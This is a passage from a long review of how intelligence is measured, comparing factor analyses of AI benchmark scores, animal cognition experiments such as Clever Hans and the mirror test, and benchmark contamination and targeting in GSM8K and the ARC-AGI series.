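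Shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Age can also weaken a correlation. When Spearman adjusted his school rankings to remove the effect of age, the correlation between pitch discrimination and schoolwork rose from 0.45 to 0.69. For AI models, the equivalent of age is release date, which strengthens the correlations among test scores. Developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, so later models tend to do better on every test.

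Krakauer measured how much improvement over time contributed to the general factor in models' benchmark scores. The data covered 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, although 58 per cent of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time, it accounted for 77 per cent, and every correlation was still positive. Improvement over time therefore explained only part of the general factor's strength.

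Krakauer also split the models by period, using four benchmarks. The first component's share peaked at 92 per cent among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It was 80 per cent among seven models from the next six months, and 64 per cent among four models released after that, when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer argues that the general factor weakened as companies stopped simply making models larger and began to specialise, but acknowledges that four models on four benchmarks are too few for any statistical test. Some of the fall might also be due to saturation, which happens when leading models score so close to a benchmark's maximum that the small differences between them may be mostly chance.

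Krakauer also found that after removing the general component from the five core benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted this as a trade-off in which models gain at one kind of task at the expense of another. The average is not evidence of a trade-off, because removing a common average creates negative correlations by itself. With two tests, subtracting the average from each score leaves remainders that are exact opposites, so their correlation is −1. With five tests that have nearly equal weights, as these did, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive may reflect real groupings, such as competition maths with graduate-level science and school maths with programming.

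Models also differ from people in having a size that anyone can look up, which developers usually measure by the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Kearns mostly recovered model size from leaderboard scores for 4,395 models on 19 sets of problems, including logic puzzles, sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the problem sets shared, and model size accounted for 47 per cent of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concluded that the general ability was an illusion.

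Some of the thesis's own results count against such a strong conclusion. Size accounted for less than half of the differences on the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between problem sets fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the human level. An analysis that included size replaced the dominant factor with two large ones, which held 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance. But an analysis without size gave almost the same result when it let scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, so the change of curve, rather than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

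Size and general ability may also not be rival explanations. A fast processor makes a computer quicker at sorting lists, compressing films and drawing graphics, so a study of fifty computers would find a strong general factor with a real common cause. Greater size might likewise give a model one general ability that helps with everything, or it might let the model learn more of many separate skills, as in Thomson's theory, and a correlation with size would fit either explanation.

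Krakauer and Kearns point out other differences between models and people. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Two people may know different things because they went to different schools, but models trained on much the same material may differ mainly in how much they learned from it. A model that knows more history will then probably know more chemistry too. Developers also know which benchmarks other people will use, and a company that trains its models to do well on them can raise many scores at once. Companies may also release only the models that did well in their own tests. Human testing has somewhat similar problems, since people practise for examinations and schools select pupils, but psychologists can at least draw a sample from a population that nobody designed to pass their tests.

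### Rating the questions instead of comparing the models

A factor score describes a model only in relation to the other models in the sample, and the factors may change when the sample does. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to avoid this by rating the questions. They wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand a question can make. Eleven are mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The last two, how unusual a question is and how long it is, make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, but they need no more skill at arithmetic.

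Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has no upper limit, although the guides group everything from 5 upwards together. In one example, a well-known puzzle, a child named Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and another child, Anne, moves it to a box while Sally is away. To work out where Sally will look, you have to understand that she wrongly believes the marble is still in the basket. The question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning with quantities.

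Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks with each of the 18 guides, and they checked its ratings against human ratings. They then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and each scale, they plotted how the chance of a correct answer changed as the questions became more demanding on that scale, and used the curve to estimate the model's level of ability. The 18 levels make up the model's ability profile.

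The profiles can explain and predict individual results, which an average score cannot do. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, averaged 79.8 per cent on problems from the AIME maths competition, but that average cannot be used to predict which problems it will get right. In a simplified example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its strong third ability does not make up for this. A general factor would average the model's levels and lose the information that matters for this question.

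The ratings were better than methods that worked directly from the wording of the questions at predicting which questions a model would get right. The advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks not used to build the predictions. Carnap wanted new concepts to be fruitful in this way. This predictive success is better evidence for the scales than agreement among raters would be, because raters might agree on something unrelated to how models behave.

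Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to examine the benchmarks, and found that many required abilities their designers had not mentioned or had no questions at some levels of the ability they were supposed to measure. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models that reason at length before answering did better on the scales for quantitative and logical reasoning and, more surprisingly, on those for understanding other minds and social situations. If only one ability had been improving, these gains should have spread across all the scales.

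The scales do a similar job to the fixed points of a thermometer. A question's logical demand stays the same whichever model attempts it, so researchers can compare a new model with an old one that they tested on different questions. But people wrote the guides, and a question that looks undemanding to a person may be hard for a machine, as when models said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. If such mistakes were common on questions with low ratings, the scales would predict badly, so their success so far suggests that the ratings capture much of what makes a question hard for language models. Researchers would need to check the ratings separately for any other kind of system. The guides also apply only to questions posed in words, so a crow or a honeybee has no profile, even though Zhou and colleagues drew their list of abilities partly from research on animals.

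## Experiments on animals

Comparative psychologists, who study how animals learn and solve problems, have been testing them for more than a century. A crow cannot read instructions or describe how it found an answer, so the experimenter has to change the situation and watch what the animal does next. The best-known case in the field is a horse named Clever Hans.

### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, spent four years teaching a horse called Hans, and by 1904 he was giving daily demonstrations. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. When asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine times and then ten, for nine tenths. He also gave the factors of 28, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and indicated which note to remove from a chord to make it pleasant. Experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.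 Fraud seemed unlikely because von Osten charged nothing and Hans also answered strangers, though less reliably.

In *Clever Hans* (1907), Oskar Pfungst explains how he found out what the horse was doing. He began with questions whose answers nobody present knew. Hans tapped the right number in 8 per cent of 49 tests when only he could see the number card, and in 98 per cent of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated the tests knowing the answers. The horse's admirers already explained such failures by supposing that Hans could sense a questioner's ignorance and lost respect for him.

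Pfungst then tried to find out which sense Hans was using. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions that people only thought, but the horse did just as well when Pfungst neither spoke nor thought the question. When Pfungst covered one of Hans's eyes with a large blinder, Hans was right in 2 of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89 per cent of the 56 in which he could. In the other 11 tests, nobody was sure whether he could see the questioner, because he strained so hard to look round the blinder.

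Earlier tests with smaller blinders had nearly led to the conclusion that Hans could answer without seeing the questioner. He was right in 24 per cent of the 25 tests in which he could not see the questioner, and in 72 per cent of the 39 in which it was unclear whether he could. Von Osten counted the unclear tests as unseen, which would make Hans right about half the time without seeing the questioner.

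Pfungst noticed the signal while watching von Osten. People who had asked a question leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads a little without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. If he bent forward without asking anything, Hans tapped. If he asked for three plus four but stayed down until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered 14. Pfungst also took the horse's role in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while each of 25 people thought of a number. All but two made similar movements, mostly of less than a millimetre, and he learned to stop at the right moment.

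Hans reacted to movements that careful human observers had missed, which was a remarkable skill but not arithmetic. Observers could not have told the two apart only by watching him answer correctly.

### Morgan's canon

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a rule for such cases in 1894. The rule, known as Morgan's canon, forbids explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, thinks it may be the most misrepresented statement in comparative psychology. One of Morgan's examples was his dog Tony, who could let himself out by lifting a gate latch with his head. Morgan had seen Tony learn this by chance, though a visitor might have thought that the dog understood latches. In the passage that Futility Closet's *Using One’s Head* (2015) quotes, Tony looks out into the road for three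 or four minutes, happens to put his head under the latch, looks elsewhere, and then finds the gate swinging open.

Many philosophers object that the canon favours the lower explanation without evidence that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* sets out several difficulties. It is often unclear which of two processes is lower. The usual candidate is associative learning, in which an animal connects a bell with food, or an action with its reward. Some researchers prefer this explanation because associative learning is so widespread, but choosing it whenever the data fit two explanations will itself make it look widespread. The lower explanation is not always the simpler one either. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argue that a single ability, understanding what others see and want, would explain many experiments on chimpanzees,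 whereas the rival account needs a separate learned rule for each result. Starzak's *Interpretations without justification* (2017) rejects the canon altogether.

Morgan's own argument for the canon was evolutionary, not an appeal to simplicity. He argued that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and should therefore be rarer. Most philosophers have thought this argument fatally flawed, but Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) defend it in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*.

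Morgan's canon seems to be a useful way to think of rival explanations but a poor way to choose between them. Some of Hans's critics held that he had memorised the answers, and others that von Osten signalled to him by putting a hand into a pocket full of carrots. Both explanations require lower mental faculties than arithmetic does, but Pfungst still had to test them, as he did von Osten's claim that Hans could calculate. Both were wrong, because Hans could rarely tap a number he had just been told, and hand movements had no effect on him.

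### Why failures prove little

Hans got credit for an ability he lacked. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake when an animal fails a test only because it is not hungry, cannot see the shapes clearly or has no hands. Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, surveyed the experiments on vertebrates in the early 1980s. After allowing for such possibilities, he found no convincing evidence that any non-human species was more intelligent than another. He attributed humans' greater intelligence to language. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985) he called this position the null hypothesis, which implied that, as far as anyone had shown, a goldfish was as intelligent as a chimpanzee.

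*The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) compares how rats and goldfish respond when a reward shrinks. Rats that have been running along an alley for 256 food pellets slow down abruptly when the reward drops to 16, and run more slowly than rats that never got more than 16. Goldfish that had been swimming for 40 worms did not slow down at all when the reward dropped to 4. The American psychologist M. E. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations, which can be disappointed, but fish do not. Macphail pointed out that rats also fail to show this effect when the reward in the alley is a sugar solution that becomes weaker. Bitterman later found that goldfish can learn to associate a colour with the lines that appear on it, which by his own account was the kind of association an expectation requires.

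Bitterman had suggested a remedy, which he called systematic variation. If a species may have failed because it was not hungry enough, the experimenter repeats the test at several levels of hunger. If the species fails at every level and another species succeeds at most of them, hunger probably does not explain the difference. The experimenter then varies the reward, the apparatus and anything else that might matter, until a difference in intelligence is the only plausible explanation left. This takes a long time, and Macphail noted that researchers had rarely done it.

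Pigeons did much better when researchers varied the conditions. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species*, review a task in which an animal sees a sample shape and has to choose the matching one from two others. Monkeys trained on two shapes can do this with new ones, which suggests that they have learned the idea of sameness. Pigeons in early studies could not. But two training shapes allow only four arrangements, so a pigeon can memorise which side to peck for each, while three shapes allow twelve. Pigeons that trained on three shapes, and had to peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, did as well as monkeys with new shapes.

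Colombo and Scarf agree with Macphail that vertebrate species do not differ in kind, but think these species differ in how much an experimenter has to adjust the conditions before an ability appears. It seems reasonable to call this a difference in intelligence. It would count as one under Chollet's definition, which rates a learner more highly if it needs less training.

Macphail's argument is also hard to refute. One success can show that an animal has an ability, but no number of failures quite proves that the ability is missing, because nobody can list every condition that might have caused them. Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that there is none, because poor experiments would fail to find one too. A 1987 commentary called his hypothesis an epitaph for the field. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence: Macphail Revisited* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) reports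 that nearly all the contributors to a recent collection accepted that species do not differ in kind, while most thought they differ in degree. *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) argues from research on birds that intelligence does vary, and that some intelligent behaviour goes beyond associative learning.

### The mirror test

In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup published what became the standard test of whether an animal recognises itself. He gave chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but later they used it to inspect parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put red dye on an eyebrow ridge and an ear. When they woke, they hardly touched the marks until he brought back the mirror, and then they touched them repeatedly. Monkeys put through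 the same procedure did not.

Many researchers took passing the mirror test as a sign of self-awareness. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* lists dolphins, Asian elephants, magpies and house crows among the other species that recognise themselves in a mirror. In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner reported a similar result with trained pigeons. Gallup objected that their procedure differed from his, but Macphail replied that this did not show that pigeons were incapable of what chimpanzees did.

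The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish, posed a harder problem for the mark test. Masanori Kohda and colleagues described their first experiments in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019). They chose the species because it watches for unusual spots on skin and has a motive to act on them. Fish with a coloured mark on the throat tried to scrape it off when they had a mirror, but not when the mirror was absent or the mark was transparent. Wrasse normally bite parasites they see on other fish, so these fish should have bitten the mirror if they had taken the reflection for another fish.

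Kohda's team pointed out that researchers now had to either credit the fish with self-awareness or decide that something else explained its behaviour, in which case something else might also explain the behaviour of the chimpanzees. The primatologist Frans de Waal doubted the evidence from the fish, writing in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* that it took a generous interpretation to call their behaviour self-inspection. They swam upside down and repeated odd movements in front of the mirror, sometimes 400 times a day, but it was only speculation that they were exploring how the reflection related to themselves.

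Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, put brown marks on 14 more fish, and all 14 scraped their throats, but only with a mirror present. Blue and green marks did not prompt scraping, perhaps because they do not look like parasites. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, used photographs. Fish that had never seen a mirror often attacked pictures of themselves as well as pictures of strangers. After passing the mirror test, they attacked their own picture less, even when it combined their face with a stranger's body, but they still attacked pictures of a stranger's face on their own body.

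The evidence that these fish recognise their own faces is now hard to dismiss, but it is much weaker evidence that they are self-aware in the way people are. The same is true of the chimpanzees' response to the dye. The effect of colour also makes the test a poor way to rank species. Wrasse seem to recognise themselves yet ignore blue spots, so an animal that ignores a red spot may not care about red spots. Rejecting the test only because a fish passed it means trusting an earlier opinion about fish over the result, much as Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did when a simple program matched university staff.

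### The transparent cylinder

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues compared 36 species, from sparrows to great apes, on tests of self-control. In one test, an animal learned to take food out of an opaque cylinder by reaching in at an open end. The experimenters then switched to a transparent cylinder, so the animal could see the food but had to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for it and hitting the wall. Its score was the proportion of ten trials in which it went to the open end on its first attempt.

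National Geographic's *This is How You Study The Evolution of Animal Intelligence* reports that species with bigger brains did better, whether or not their brains were large for their bodies. This was surprising because many scientists had thought relative size mattered more. But two years later, Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows, whose brains are far smaller than those of great apes, did about as well as the apes on the cylinder task.

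To investigate what the scores meant, Jayden van Horik and colleagues then gave the cylinder task to pheasants they had reared in the same conditions, along with a similar task in which food was behind a transparent barrier. They reported in 2018 that birds that had tried one task did better on the other, apparently because they had learned how transparent obstacles work. Birds that persisted longest in a separate task made more mistakes. The two tasks ranked the birds differently, although both were supposed to measure self-control, so they did not meet Campbell and Fiske's requirement that measures of one trait should agree.

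An animal that scores badly may have plenty of self-control but no experience of glass. Differences in experience make the score of any one species hard to interpret, but they would explain the link with brain size only if the larger-brained animals had also met more transparent objects. To separate the effects of self-control and experience, experimenters would have to give all the animals similar practice with transparent objects before the test.

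### Tools

Charles Darwin knew that chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, so people looking for a uniquely human ability tended to choose making tools rather than using them. The anthropologist Kenneth Oakley called his 1949 book on human origins *Man the Tool-Maker*. Then in 1960, at Gombe in what is now Tanzania, Jane Goodall saw wild chimpanzees push grass stems into termite mounds and eat the termites that clung on. They also stripped the leaves from twigs so that they could use them in the same way. Louis Leakey, who had sent her there, replied that scientists would have to redefine tools, redefine man or accept chimpanzees as human.

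After scientists stopped treating tool-making as the mark of humans, they kept looking for another. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, describe chimpanzees that improve a tool step by step, sometimes before using it, which suggests that the animals know what shape they want. But Pothos and Widdows think animals innovate only through gradual trial and error, while human inventors sometimes have a sudden realisation.

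Sudden insight is not a reliable benchmark for intelligence either. Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees stood on boxes to reach a banana, and he took this as evidence of insight. In 1984 Epstein and colleagues found that pigeons could solve a version of the problem after suitable training. Researchers could conclude that pigeons have insight, or that the task does not require it. The same question arose when Betty, a New Caledonian crow, bent a wire into a hook to retrieve food.

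### Comparing animals with people

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that many comparisons with humans are unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that people have an inflated idea of their own abilities, and that using it as a standard "loads the deck against animal mentality". He calls this habit anthropofabulation. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth similarly notes that simple, unconscious processes explain more human behaviour than people expect. If experimenters deny a crow credit for insight because it may have followed cues in its surroundings, they should also check whether people solve the same puzzle that way.

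People can also be too quick to attribute intelligence. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed volunteers a film of three moving shapes, and almost all the volunteers described the film in human terms, for example as a fight or a chase.

Some reference to humans is probably unavoidable. When primatologists collected reports of deception in monkeys and apes, they had to start from the human idea of tricking someone. The philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that this idea was a useful way to group behaviour that researchers could then analyse and regroup. Even Macphail, who declined to define intelligence, chose his tests by two features of human intelligence, its generality and its dependence on learning. He therefore did not consider a songbird more intelligent than other birds just because it could learn songs.

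Buckner's objection is a good reason to measure what people do instead of assuming it. Researchers can also compare mistakes. Alex Taylor and colleagues argue that an animal could solve a problem through many different processes, and that researchers need its errors and biases to narrow down the possibilities. If children and crows make the same unusual mistake, that is better evidence that they solve the problem in the same way than if both succeed.

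Researchers have used tasks from animal experiments to compare people with AI systems. The Animal-AI Testbed is a simulated three-dimensional world in which a player looks for food. In 2019 it had 300 tasks in 12 categories. Some require the player to go round an obstacle to reach the food, or to work out that food still exists after it has rolled out of sight. In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 AI agents from a 2019 competition with 52 children aged 6 to 10. The agents did about as well as the children at simple navigation, but worse at detours and at keeping track of hidden objects. Both groups did badly at using tools.

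These agents are much weaker than current systems, so the result matters mainly as an example of the method. The children did the same tasks, which answers Buckner's objection, but they already had years of experience with walls and hidden objects. Like the pheasants that had already encountered a transparent barrier, they may have done better partly because the problems were familiar.

### Octopuses, plants and slime moulds

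The ancestors of octopuses and their relatives split from those of vertebrates more than 550 million years ago, so if octopuses are intelligent, most of their intelligence probably evolved separately from ours. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto let octopuses watch others that had learned to attack either a red ball or a white one. The watchers then usually attacked the same colour. Cuttlefish, which are close relatives of octopuses, appear to remember what they ate, where and when. Octopuses may be the best candidate for a second, independent example of intelligence, but researchers still disagree about whether they reason about causes.

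The evidence for plants is weaker. The sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, folds its leaves when disturbed. In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted plants a short distance until the leaves stopped folding, and found that the leaves still stayed open when the plants were dropped a month later. Psychologists call this habituation, and Macphail included it among the simple kinds of learning he compared across vertebrates. In 2016 Gagliano's team also reported that pea seedlings could learn to grow towards a fan if its breeze had previously signalled where light would appear. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, hid from the person judging the results which treatment each plant had received, and did not find the effect.

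The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with no nervous system. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let one spread through a maze and put food at two points. It withdrew from the dead ends and left a thick tube along the shortest route between them, which the researchers took as a sign of "primitive intelligence". But the cell does not need a map of the maze to do this, because tubes that carry more fluid grow wider while the others shrink. If the same maze were made of wire and a battery connected to the two points, most of the current would take the shortest route too. Psychologists say that a rat has learned a maze when it does better on later attempts. A test that requires only one solution cannot distinguish this kind of learning from a physical process like the current in the wire.

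## Experiments that separate an AI system's score from its ability

Someone who doubted that the slime mould had learned anything could put it in a second maze and see whether it did better. Researchers can test AI systems in a similar way, with more freedom than Pfungst had with Hans. They can ask a language model the same question a thousand times, change a single word and ask again, or test the model without the software around it. But most companies keep their training data secret, so researchers often don't know which questions were in it.

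As with Hans and the pigeons, a system's score can be higher than its ability warrants because it has found another way to get the answers, or lower because the test conditions hinder it.

### New versions of old questions

The most familiar worry about a high score is contamination. The school maths problems in GSM8K have been online with their answers since 2021, so a model that gets 80 per cent of them right could have solved them, memorised them, or done some of each.

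In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, had people write about 1,200 new problems without using AI. The new set, GSM1k, matched GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers, and the researchers kept it private. Some families of models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time hardly dropped. The researchers also calculated how likely each model was to produce GSM8K's problems word for word, and the models most likely to do so tended to drop furthest.

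This is good evidence of contamination, but contamination can explain only part of the score. A model that falls from 80 to 72 per cent has still solved most of a set of problems it could not have seen.

A team at Apple built GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and having a program fill each one with 50 combinations of names and numbers. Changing the names affected scores slightly, and changing the numbers had a larger effect. The team then added sentences that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five from the total. Additions like this lowered scores by as much as 65 per cent.

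The Apple team concluded that the models were imitating reasoning they had seen in training. The problem with the five kiwis is weaker evidence for this than the effect of changing only the numbers. School problems seldom include a number that the solver should ignore, so a child might also subtract the five kiwis, and the team had no results from children for comparison. But a child who can do a sum with 44 kiwis can usually still do it when the number changes to 47.

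### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Those models are long out of date, and the leading ones now get nearly all of GSM8K right, but they still occasionally get close variants of a question wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

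The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, those five averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best reached 92.4 per cent. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time and makes mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time.

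Questions about visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the leading models' wrong answers on this exam, and extra time to reason helped much less with these than with text. So the weakness that the Apple team found in 2024 seems to have shrunk a good deal for written problems.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because of how Kelly and colleagues chose its questions. They wrote new questions based on the kinds of mistakes that people share on social media, and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. A vision test made up only of optical illusions would similarly exaggerate how poorly people see. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, had a similar filter. Its organisers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer, which is why the first results were so much lower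 than those on popular tests, where chatbots were scoring above 90 per cent (University of Sydney, 2026).

Whether the 97 or the 86 is the better measure of ability depends on the purpose. One success in many attempts is enough when someone can check the answer, as mathematicians can check a proof. A machine that reads prescriptions needs to be right every time, and Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks don't show this second figure.

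### Goodhart's law

Contamination can be accidental, but companies also compete on benchmark scores, which gives them a reason to raise a score by whatever means is easiest. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when British governments were trying to manage the economy through the money supply. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

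As long as nobody trains for the test, the main way to get GSM8K's math problems right is to understand them and do the arithmetic, so a higher score is decent evidence of that ability. But a company can raise its model's score by improving the model's reasoning, by training it on thousands of similar problems, or by training it to give answers in exactly the form the marking program accepts. An outsider cannot tell from the score alone which of these the company did.

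Such scores still have some value despite the law, because pupils who work through past papers learn some maths as well as exam technique. The easier the technique is to learn compared with the maths, the more a score misleads, so benchmark makers look for questions that technique alone can't answer. Chollet has been doing this for longer than most.

### Puzzles that nobody should be able to prepare for

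Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with small coloured grids. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one that gives the solver two examples, each a pair of grids. The first grid in each pair contains red line segments. In the second, each red segment has a cyan diamond around it, symmetrical on both sides. The solver has to work out the rule from these examples and draw the right diamonds on a new grid with red segments. Each puzzle has a different rule. An answer counts only if every cell is correct, and the solver gets two attempts.

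The puzzles have to be easy for people and new to the machine. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that nobody should be able to prepare for any of them in advance, and report that two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. These requirements guard against misleading scores. A machine cannot solve a new puzzle from memory, and if people find the puzzle easy without special knowledge, a machine's failure is probably not due to an obscure fact it never learned.

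AI systems made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical report of the non-profit that now runs the benchmark, reports that the first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Companies meanwhile made language models far larger, and the models' scores rose on most other benchmarks but hardly at all on this one. In 2024 a contest entry reached 53.5 per cent by briefly retraining its model on each puzzle's examples before answering.

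That December OpenAI presented a preview of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The preview scored nearly 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, although the version OpenAI later released did worse. The preview cost about $4,500 per puzzle, and OpenAI had trained it on some of the public practice puzzles.

The designers take the long plateau and sudden jump as evidence that ARC-AGI-1 measured an ability that model size alone does not provide. They add that even in March 2026, new models that answered without such reasoning did poorly on it. Both kinds of model were trained on much the same internet text, so if the answers had been in the training data, both should have benefited.

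In March 2025 the designers released ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the original format but requires several steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes on each puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the original kind. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025. GPT-5 scored 9.9 per cent that August and xAI's Grok 4 about 16. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent. Smaller systems improved almost as quickly. The annual contest limits computing power and keeps its final puzzles secret. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026.

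### Training on look-alikes

The designers suspect that some of this progress came from preparation after all. People see an ARC puzzle as coloured squares, but a language model receives it as rows of digits. The designers' code is arbitrary, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, but the model's written reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

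Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training included plenty of ARC material. That seems likely, but it doesn't mean the model had seen the hidden puzzles it was solving. A model could have learned the colour code from the hundreds of public practice puzzles, or from people discussing them online.

Chollet and his fellow designers worry more about a subtler shortcut. A company could have a model write new puzzles in the ARC style and solve them, use a program to check the solutions, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. Each hidden puzzle would then closely resemble something in training, even though none had been leaked. The designers believe that something like this has happened to both early versions of the benchmark, by accident or on purpose, but concede that they cannot measure how much it raised scores.

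Two very small systems give a rough idea of what is possible with and without such training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that trained only on ARC data, for about four hours on one processor. It solved about 76 per cent of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, close to the o3 preview's score, and about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but it can do nothing else. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters, starts from random values, and trains only on the puzzle in front of it. It solved about 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. It cannot have memorised any puzzle, so leaks did not raise its score, though its designers' knowledge of the format shaped how they built it.

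The first of these results shows that a system with no general ability can do well on ARC-AGI-1, so a high score alone does not prove that a system has general ability. A large language model may still have solved the puzzles by general reasoning.

The designers responded in March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a coloured grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people who were also new to the game. Only 25 of the games are public, and the designers deliberately made the hidden ones different from those. They also compared the games with one another and treated two as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions.

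No leading model scored above 0.5 per cent at first. Over the next few months, scores rose from 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Anthropic's Opus 5 then scored 30.2 per cent. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning and noted that the model had translated games into algebra without prompting.

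But Opus 5 was also the first of these models developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Guanghan Ning checked whether this had helped its score, using Witness, his private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. On Witness, Opus 5 did about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5 and a rival model, Kimi K3. It improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game built from common elements, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

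Ning thinks this fits a model that has trained on games of this type, although the results cannot show what Anthropic used in training. The comparison is informative because, like GSM1k, it uses a second set of problems of the same kind that companies have not seen. Establishing the pattern would take more than a couple of games, and better reasoning and targeted training could both have contributed to the score.

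### The software around the model

A language model on its own only produces text. To play a game it needs a harness, software that shows it the grid, sends its moves and controls what it can look back on. A harness can also include tools, advice or whole strategies, and these can change the score a lot.

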